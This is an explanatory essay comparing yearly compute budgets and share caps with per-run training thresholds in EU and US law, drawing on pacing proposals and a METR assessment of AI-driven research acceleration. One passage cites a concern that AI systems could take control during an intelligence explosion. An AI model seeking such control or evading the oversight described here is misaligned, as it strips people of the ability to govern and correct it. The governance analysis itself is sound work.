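# Compute budgets for AI developers and states as an alternative to limits on single training runs

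## What a compute budget is and how it differs from a limit on each training run

A compute budget is a limit on all the computation that one AI developer or state may use for AI over a set period, such as a year. "Compute" means the calculations that chips perform to train, test or run AI models. The developer or state may use its budget on one large model or many small experiments, and all of it counts towards the same total. Existing rules on advanced AI in the European Union and the United States instead start from the compute used to train a single model.

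No enacted law appears to impose a compute budget. The idea drew attention after employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. The signatories feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of capability. An early copy of the letter had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, in statements that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

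The signatories wanted a means of slowing down, though Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Their statement does not mention compute. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that third parties could verify. In November Dean and Larsen (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies publish audited figures for how they divide their chips among uses, so that outsiders could check a shift away from research on more capable AI.

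### Chips, operations and what developers do with them

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimal places. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion (9.89×10^14) FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. Developers also use newer Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. To add up a mixed fleet, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. No large fleet runs at its peak speed for long, because chips wait for data and for one another. The fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve is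 called their utilisation.

Totals and speeds are easy to mix up. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the threshold in a 2024 California bill as 10^26 operations "per second", but the bill's figure was a total. A speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would require about a hundred billion H100s.

The best-known use of a fleet is the training run, a long computation that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model performs well. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the internet. In post-training, developers then correct and extend the model's behaviour by training it on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or rewarding successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning). According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, pretraining took roughly 99% of the compute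 that went into a model when lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds. By mid-2025, the industry observers they cite estimated that post-training took 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to grow.

AI developers run far more experiments than final training runs. They try new algorithms, test different data, and pursue ideas that come to nothing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) includes an estimate that research and experiments, rather than final training runs, took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The same seems to be true at other companies. A rule about the training compute of finished models therefore does not cover most R&D compute.

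Inference means running an existing model. It is external when the user is a paying customer and internal when the developer's own staff or software agents use the model. Inference had little effect on a model's capability until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which performs better the longer it computes before answering. Inference also happens during training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer then trains it on the results. Dean and Larsen count those attempts as internal inference, though others might just as reasonably count them as training.

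### An example developer

Take a developer with the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s, running at 40% utilisation. Its average speed is

1,000,000 × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.96×10^20 FLOP/s.

A year of 365 days has 31,536,000 seconds, so in a year the fleet performs

3.96×10^20 FLOP/s × 3.15×10^7 s ≈ 1.25×10^28 FLOP.

A fleet of this size is large but no longer exceptional. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in December 2025 is 1,743,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from about 1.25 to 2.19 million. The example developer has a little under three fifths of that, which is close to the 996,000 at Meta's AI laboratory and somewhat below Anthropic's 1,190,000. These numbers go out of date fast. OpenAI had about 386,000 a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, a million H100-equivalents can simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading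 model of 2023.

How such a developer divides its chips matters as much as how many it has. Dean and Larsen drew up an illustrative allocation for a company that is not pacing itself. Applied to the example fleet it looks like this:

| Use | Share of chip time | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 640,000 |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2% | 20,000 |
| Other customer use | 19% | 190,000 |
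| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that look for misuse) | 4% | 40,000 |
| Other R&D | 4% | 40,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 70,000 |

Capabilities R&D is the work that makes AI systems more capable. Dean and Larsen count training, experiments on algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of data, and internal inference that supports any of these. They also include the 2% of chip time spent serving customers whose conversations the company trains on, because those conversations are also research material. This brings capabilities R&D in the wide sense to 66% of chip time. Another 19% goes only to serving customers, so customers receive 21% in all. The idle share covers spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

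The allocation is an invented example that gives research a large share. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. Two thirds for capabilities work is therefore plausible for a company that puts research first, but probably too high for one with as many customers as OpenAI.

Taking 66% of 1.25×10^28 gives about 8.2×10^27 FLOP a year for capabilities R&D. The estimate is rough because Dean and Larsen divide up hours of chip time, not operations. An idle chip performs no operations, and a chip serving customers may reach a different utilisation from one in a training run.

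### What the thresholds in current law do

A per-run threshold is a rule that takes effect when one model or training run uses more than a stated number of FLOP. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, the developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.

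If the Commission is not persuaded, the developer must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and levy fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

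Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

California set its threshold ten times higher. Its SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The term "per-run" is therefore slightly loose, because the count covers successive rounds of training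 on the same model. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

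New York's RAISE Act now follows the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed its amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its one outright prohibition bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Any developer can meet that condition, however much compute it uses.

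None of these statutes caps training compute. If the example developer put its whole fleet on one model, it would pass the European threshold in about seven hours and the American one in a little under three days. Its duties would then begin, but it could go on to 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP without reaching another compute threshold. Its yearly total equals 125 runs of 10^26 FLOP. The American thresholds would not apply to it at all if it kept each run just below that size, a practice called run splitting when the runs are really parts of one effort.

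### Rules that depend on the company

Revenue tests like the $500 million one are a different kind of trigger, called entity-based, in which a company's size or spending determines whether rules apply to it. California and New York use this trigger as a second step, after the model threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, argued that it should be the main trigger. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open what covered companies would have to do.

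Their case rests largely on the weaknesses of counting compute separately for each model. OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1. It was far smaller and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, yet it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Dozens of such small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. It is also hard to define how much compute a model used. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include compute used to produce synthetic training data, compute lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or compute spent on a failed trial of a new technique. Some risks also don't come from a model's properties. If a company guards an important algorithm badly and a foreign government obtains it, no rule about models would address the harm.

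These are good reasons not to let one model's training compute decide who falls under regulation. But a spending test can miss dangerous models built by companies that spend less. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day build models that pose catastrophic risks, and that further laws may then be necessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor a high spending threshold because it exempts start-ups and lets the limited number of regulators focus on the five to ten American firms that matter most.

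New York came close to adopting a test that added up compute spending across models. According to a legal note on JD Supra, the original RAISE Act defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced this with the revenue test. Even the original test only triggered duties and did not cap spending. A developer that spent just over $100 million would have had the same duties as one that spent $10 billion.

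### What changes when the total has a ceiling

Suppose the example developer had a budget of 6.25×10^27 FLOP a year, half of what its fleet can do, and all its compute counted. It could run at its normal rate, use up the budget at the end of June, and shut down until January. It could instead run the fleet at half speed all year, or drop some projects and keep the rest going. The developer would be free to choose unless the rule also contained a sublimit, for example on the largest single run. Now suppose that only capabilities R&D counted. The developer uses 8.2×10^27 FLOP a year for that work, so the same budget would last until early October, and it could keep serving customers for the rest of the year.

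This kind of ceiling removes some of the questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. A regulator who adds up all of a developer's compute does not have to decide which model a failed run or a batch of synthetic data belongs to, because both count toward the same total. But if the budget exempts some uses, the regulator has to separate those from the rest. If serving customers is exempt and research is not, for example, somebody has to decide how to classify the 2% of customer use that later becomes training data. The regulator also needs a record of all the chips a developer owns or rents, whereas a threshold requires only the training history of each model.

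A legislature could also combine these rules by using a spending test to decide which companies receive a budget, setting the budget as a number of FLOP or as a percentage of each company's own compute (a share cap), and keeping the existing per-run thresholds for safety testing and incident reports. A state's compute is counted the same way, but the total has to cover every developer and data centre the state is responsible for.

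## Deciding whether a budget would do what a per-run limit cannot

Suppose a government went further than California or New York and forbade any training run above a certain size, T. A developer could obey the rule and still use every chip it has by doing one run of size T after another. If the government instead set only a yearly compute budget, B, the developer's total would be limited, but it could use all of B on one enormous run.

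### Many runs of the permitted size, or one very large run

The example developer's yearly compute of 1.25×10^28 FLOP is enough for 125 runs of 10^26 FLOP, so a per-run limit of that size would take nothing off its total. Now suppose that the government instead sets a share cap, which lets the developer use 15% of its compute for capabilities R&D. That comes to

0.15 × 1.25×10^28 ≈ 1.9×10^27 FLOP a year,

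which is enough for a single run nineteen times as large as the per-run limit would have allowed. The whole fleet could finish that run in about 55 days, if the control period is long enough for the developer to bunch its use in this way.

| Rule | Largest possible run in a year | Most capabilities R&D in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.25×10^28 FLOP | 1.25×10^28 FLOP |
| Per-run limit of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 1.25×10^28 FLOP |
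| Share cap of 15% | 1.9×10^27 FLOP | 1.9×10^27 FLOP |
| Both | 10^26 FLOP | 1.9×10^27 FLOP |

A per-run limit addresses the danger that one very large model has abilities nobody expected, by limiting the increase in training compute from models people have already tested to the next one. A budget addresses the danger that a developer improves its AI faster than anyone can follow, whether through one large model, many small ones, or research not yet used in any model.

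A regulator with both concerns needs both rules. The simplest way to combine them is a budget with a sublimit on the largest run. The sublimit is redundant only if the whole budget is smaller than the largest run the regulator would accept. For the example developer and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the budget would have to be below 1% of the developer's yearly compute, which would nearly shut down its research.

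Researchers have not settled how capable a system built from separately trained pieces could be. But a developer can split an effort in several ways, and a per-run count handles some of them much better than others.

The simplest way around a per-run limit is to spread one run over several data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a blog post from late 2024, discusses proposals that would have made data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. A customer could avoid the check by renting from three or four data centres and staying below the threshold at each. This is a serious flaw in a rule that applies to each data centre, but a smaller one in a rule that applies to each model, such as California's, because compute from every data centre still counts toward the model's total, provided the developer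 reports it honestly.

Splitting the work among several models is harder to deal with. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI points out that regulators typically count only the student's training, although much of what the student learns depends on the teacher's compute. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers also use compute on reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and on synthetic training data. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the 2023 US executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model.

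Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose corrections to how compute is counted toward a threshold. They estimate that reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed for a new one by a factor of up to about ten, and recommend that regulators allow for this when they decide whether the new model passes the threshold. They propose other corrections for fine-tuning, enlarging a trained model, and letting a model compute longer when it answers. Each correction depends on an estimate of how much compute the technique saves, and someone would have to revise those estimates as techniques change.

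With a budget, the regulator can skip most of this, because compute for the teacher, the student and the rest all counts toward the same total. A developer could still get around the budget by moving work into another year or to another company, so the rule also has to set a control period and specify whose budget each piece of work counts against.

### The research that happens outside training runs

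The second argument for budgets is that thresholds do not cover the experiments that take up most research compute. This would hold even if no developer tried to evade a threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on R&D and $2 billion on inference. Denain and Wu, also of Epoch AI, write that before a final run begins, a developer has to spend R&D money on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of which ideas work, and whole models that it never releases.

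R&D takes a large share of compute at other companies too. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's finances that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which puts R&D at about 60% of the total, but it calls these figures somewhat speculative. The figures for two Chinese developers are firmer because both published accounts when they listed their shares. R&D took almost 80% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 and about 95% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year. Both companies had few customers to serve at the time.

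Final training runs may now be smaller than outsiders assumed. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A ban on runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have left most of Anthropic's releases that year untouched, though such a ban would have sounded severe when lawmakers first chose that number.

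Such runs would take up only a small part of the example developer's research programme. Ten models of 10^26 FLOP each would need 10^27 FLOP, about 12% of the 8.2×10^27 that the developer uses for capabilities R&D in a year. The other 88% would go to everything else on Denain and Wu's list. Under a 15% share cap, the developer could still train all ten models, but it would have only about 0.9×10^27 FLOP left for its other research, down from 7.2×10^27. It would have to choose between releasing fewer models and giving up nearly nine tenths of that other research.

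If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a frontier model, a budget of 1.9×10^27 FLOP leaves room for many of them, so it would not stop a developer from training one. A budget mainly affects how quickly developers find the improvements that make next year's model better than this year's at the same size.

### Software overhang

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland, who works with Dean and Larsen at the AI Futures Project, objects to any plan that delays large training runs but lets research continue. During the delay, researchers keep finding better algorithms and data. These improvements accumulate because the developer cannot yet use them in a large model. Lifland calls this stock of unused progress a "software overhang".

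The mechanism can be explained using effective compute, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose, for illustration, that research triples this efficiency every year, and that a government delays a run of 10^26 FLOP for two years while experiments continue. When the run goes ahead, it has the same effect as a run of 9×10^26 FLOP would have had at the start of the delay. Outsiders see no new model during those two years, and the model that then arrives includes all the efficiency gains made in the meantime.

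Lifland names two dangers in this. Progress could come in a sudden burst once the authorities approve the run, which is roughly the opposite of what they wanted from a delay. And because the overhang consists of knowledge, China could steal it, or it could leak to other developers who are under no delay.

A standing per-run limit has a similar weakness. If the law fixes the limit at 10^26 FLOP and research keeps tripling efficiency, the best model a developer can legally train gets better every year. A budget fixed in FLOP also loosens, but more slowly, because the compute used for efficiency research has to come out of the budget.

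How large an overhang would grow is uncertain. Epoch AI has suggested that much of the measured gain in software efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that help more in larger runs. If so, some of the apparent research progress came from the growth of the runs themselves, and a freeze on run size would slow it. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also considers it possible that some algorithms only become useful at new scales. These effects would make the overhang smaller than the simple multiplication suggests. But a developer that already had such algorithms would benefit from them as soon as it could train a bigger model, so there would still be a burst of progress when the freeze ended.

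### How much a budget would slow research

To estimate the effect of a budget, one needs some idea of how much research depends on compute. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula that he takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Progress here means how fast efficiency improves. Labour is the work of having ideas and writing the code to test them, whether people or AI systems do it. R&D compute runs the tests that show which ideas work. Progress requires both ideas to test and compute to test them. The exponents add up to one, so a developer that doubled both labour and R&D compute would double its rate of progress.

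In the example allocation, 66% of chip time goes to capabilities R&D. A share cap of 15% cuts that to 0.15/0.66, or about 23% of its former level. If the same people go on working just as productively, labour is unchanged and progress falls to

0.227^0.45 ≈ 0.51,

or 51% of its former speed. Research that used to take a year would take almost two.

Now suppose that the labour consists of AI agents that run on the same R&D compute. The cap then cuts labour to 23% as well, and the result is

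0.227^0.55 × 0.227^0.45 = 0.227.

Progress falls to about 23%, so a year's research takes more than four years. In a company where people and AI agents each do half the work, labour would drop to about 61% and progress to about 39%.

At these speeds, a delay in training would build up a much smaller overhang. If normal research triples efficiency in a year, research at 51% of that speed multiplies it by about 1.75, and research at 23% by about 1.3.

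All these results depend on the form of the formula. In it, labour and compute are partial substitutes, so a developer with fewer chips can make up some of the loss by choosing experiments more carefully. If no substitution were possible, and the developer started with the two inputs in balance, cutting compute to 23% of its original level would also cut progress to 23%, even with every researcher still at work. The formula also holds the exponents constant over a cut of more than three quarters, and nobody has observed a leading developer go through a cut like that.

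The 23% figure also assumes that each unit of compute provides a fixed amount of AI labour, but better models would raise that amount. With R&D compute down to 23%, a 3.4-fold increase in labour would restore the original speed of progress. The developer might achieve this increase with agents that do more useful work per FLOP. It could do so much more easily if the rule exempted internal inference, because it could then run more agents on the chips that the cap had freed.

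Finally, the formula compares a developer under a cap with the same developer without one, but the developer's compute may be growing in both cases. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at about three times a year. If a developer's compute grew fourfold each year, as Anthropic's spending does, 15% of its fleet in about thirteen months would match 66% of its fleet today. Its research would then be back at today's scale, though still below what it could have reached without the share cap.

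### The disputed evidence from Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how labour and compute combine comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined it for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

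According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its main estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI capabilities index, was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

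The cause of the current acceleration matters more for budgets than the exact speed. Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

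Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers several times more productive, they would have had many more ideas to test, and the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute. If labour and R&D compute rose by the same factor, then by the formula labour would account for 55% of the resulting gain and compute for 45%. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, Tadepalli concludes that AI labour caused less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because Anthropic could have expanded its experiments while its training compute grew at the old rate.

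Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, and this is the weak point in the argument. To get more research compute, Anthropic would have had to buy more chips or take them away from customers and training runs, and it may have found that too expensive to do in full proportion to its researchers' speedup. Also, if the extra compute was worth having only because AI had made the researchers faster, one could fairly credit AI with the whole gain.

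Davidson reads the same assessment in nearly the opposite way. He assumes that labour growth sped up but compute growth did not. If that is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of compute, which is evidence against the view of economists who expect a shortage of experiments to stop such a speed-up almost at once. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. If Tadepalli is right that R&D compute rose too, the doubling is much weaker evidence against those economists' view.

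Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, shows how much the assumption matters. She estimates that software efficiency would have to improve two to three times as fast as before for AI to double the pace of overall progress. If labour and experiment compute are about equally important and compute does not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She thinks the figure may now be closer to ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. If compute rose in step with labour, a two- to threefold increase in each would have been enough at the start.

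A tenfold speed-up requires more than writing ten times as much code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even for a fourfold speed-up, AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as in programming. When the post appeared, its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a fourfold speed-up.

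An outside record of how Anthropic divided its chips over the year would narrow the disagreement. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has published its own figures on compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

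The dispute mostly affects what a budget should count. If Tadepalli is right, experiments need so much compute that capping them would by itself slow research considerably. If AI labour did most of the research and experiments matter less than the formula implies, a cap on experiments alone would achieve little. For example, with exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, the cut from 66% to 15% would leave progress at 86% of its former speed as long as labour was unchanged. But AI labour also runs on chips, so if the budget covered the agents too and they did all the research labour, progress would fall to 23% of its former speed whichever exponents were right.

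### What per-run thresholds do well

Pistillo and Villalobos list many loopholes in compute thresholds, but also call the thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Epoch AI, in an article that also describes what the compute count leaves out, says that a developer decides roughly how much compute a run will get before it starts, that auditors can check the figure afterwards, and that the number means the same thing at every company. It expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute.

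Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as a way to decide which models to test. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive, and most models plainly don't have any, so a threshold spares their developers from having to test them. It also applies before release, whereas a rule based on the number of users can't apply until people are already using the model. Any restrictions then depend on what the tests find.

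A budget cannot serve that purpose, because it does not show which of a developer's models is dangerous, and a developer well inside its budget could release a model that nobody has examined. If the aim is to examine every frontier model, Kaplan's figure is a reason to lower the threshold or add a second test, such as the model's measured performance.

The Transformer article also argues that developers are unlikely to cheat, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret model and lie to the government, with a good chance of being found out. This is persuasive for very large runs, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the example developer's whole fleet for about a month and many employees would know. Ten thousand small experiments that use the same total compute are much easier to pass off as something else, so a budget is harder to check than a per-run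 limit.

But the advantage shrinks once a government wants to forbid large runs, not just test the models they produce. Lifland points out that the government must then ensure that no run is taking place on chips it doesn't know about. It needs a complete compute inventory and a record of what the chips in it are doing.

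## Choosing the quantity to limit: total operations, share of capacity or speed

The 15% share cap is one way to write a budget. A government could instead make a developer reserve part of its compute for customers and safety research, allow it a fixed number of operations a year, or limit the speed at which it computes. A government could pick figures that make all four rules equally strict for today's fleets, but the leading companies' fleets grow several-fold each year, so the rules would soon allow very different amounts of research.

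### A maximum share for research

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. This is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use it to adopt a more durable policy.

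A company calculates its share by dividing the chip-hours it spent on capabilities R&D by its total chip-hours, with better chips given more weight. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a detailed draft definition of capabilities R&D. Dean and Larsen suggest a new disclosure every two weeks. The company can use the chips that the cap frees for other work. In a second illustrative allocation, capabilities work drops from 66% to 20% of chip time, customers' share rises to 51%, safeguard classifiers and other R&D take 11% each, and the idle share stays at 7%.

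Both allocations include idle chips in the total. If the cap did the same, a company could buy old, cheap chips and leave them switched off, and for every 100 H100-equivalents it bought, it would be allowed to use 15 more for research. Excluding idle chips would prevent this and lower an honest company's allowance only slightly, from 150,000 H100-equivalents to 139,500 for the example developer.

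### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), an earlier plan from the AI Futures Project, limits capabilities R&D indirectly, by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities R&D. The minimum for safety research would start much lower, at 5% for example, and rise once the work was producing progress on safety without much progress on capabilities.

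They assume that even published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute. The two minimums leave the example developer 50,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities R&D, and the help from safety research would make these as effective as 100,000. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, capabilities research would then run at about 43% of its former speed, compared with 51% under the 15% cap. Without that help from safety research, it would run at 31%.

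A minimum share for customers only works as intended if there are enough customers. The example developer serves its customers with 210,000 H100-equivalents, but the rule would require 700,000. It could cut prices until demand more than tripled. If that failed and idle chips counted towards the total, it would have to sell most of its fleet to comply. If idle chips did not count, it could switch off 700,000 H100-equivalents and divide the other 300,000 in the required proportions: 210,000 for customers, 75,000 for safety research and 15,000 for capabilities R&D, which is a tenth of what the 15% cap would allow. A popular company could therefore do far more research than an unpopular one with the same chips, and both would have a reason to sell their services below cost.

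The AI Futures Project's simplest option is to require that 100% of the compute a company uses goes to serving customers. This amounts to a pause, since any chip not serving a customer would have to sit idle. The group offers it as a stopgap. The weaknesses it identifies are that companies might generate research data in advance for later use, and that their human staff would keep finding ways to make models run more efficiently.

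The group also sees a weakness in every constant percentage. Most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when the systems are more dangerous and could also do more of the safety research. It proposes measuring the capabilities of the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjusting the percentages as those models improve. Another remedy is to add a deployment lag, a rule that companies may use only models of a certain age for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), judge a cap about as good as a lag or slightly better. Ideally, they would have both, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect in the long term.

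### Percentages of a growing fleet

A share cap allows more research every time the company buys chips. If the company's compute grows by a factor g each year, and a cap cuts the research share from s₀ to s, research compute returns to its old level after

t = ln(s₀/s) / ln(g) years.

With a cut from 66% to 15% and fourfold annual growth, this is ln(4.4)/ln(4), or about 1.07 years. With Lifland's example of a 10% cap, it is about 1.36 years.

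The fourfold figure is based on Josh You's measurements of Anthropic's spending, not its compute. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a dollar buys more computation each year as chips improve, unless shortages push prices up. Epoch AI shows how much growth in spending, power capacity and compute can differ. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasts imply that the power capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic is growing 2.5- to 3-fold this year. Epoch AI expects their compute, measured in H100-equivalents, to grow about fourfold as a result, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

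Fourfold is therefore a reasonable guess for compute too, at least for now. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates, and growth at that rate would offset a share cap's initial effect in less than a year. This would take about 15 months for a company that grew only as fast as the world's total AI computing capacity, which has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Global growth may slow further, since the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). At 2.5-fold growth, the company would need about 19 months.

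The cap still delays the developer after that date, because it reaches each level of research compute about thirteen months late. If progress depended only on research compute, every advance would also come about thirteen months late. This delay is close to Dean and Larsen's one-year estimate, but the match may be a coincidence, because their estimate is for a period in which AI systems do most of the research.

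*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the same point with a model of growth rates. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In the model, algorithms improve through experiments that use compute, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other. A rule therefore has to slow compute growth to slow progress permanently. A share cap lowers the amount of research compute once but doesn't change its growth rate, so progress should eventually return to its old pace, with a lasting delay.

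The paper acknowledges that its assumption about experiments is contestable and that this assumption rules out a runaway in which software improves itself without more chips. If such a runaway is possible, a share cap may do little more than delay its start.

A government could keep the percentage and lower it every year. If capacity grew fourfold each year, the cap would have to fall from 15% to 3.75% after one year and to 0.94% after two to hold research compute steady. Companies would probably fight every reduction, whereas a cap in fixed units would need no new decision.

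A constant percentage also encourages companies to buy chips. Under a 15% cap, a company needs about 6.7 more chips for each one it wants to add to research. This makes research expensive, but a company may accept the expense if it can rent the other 5.7 to customers. When the cap ended, all those chips would be available for research, and the developer could immediately go from 15% back to 66%, a 4.4-fold increase. The AI Futures Project calls such unused potential "dry tinder" and worries that it could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

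### A fixed yearly total

The Substack essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a fixed annual limit on the compute each company can use for R&D. A tax would rise steeply just below the limit, and a separate cap would apply to single training runs. A company could earn a larger allowance with an approved safety case, a structured argument that it can manage the resulting faster progress.

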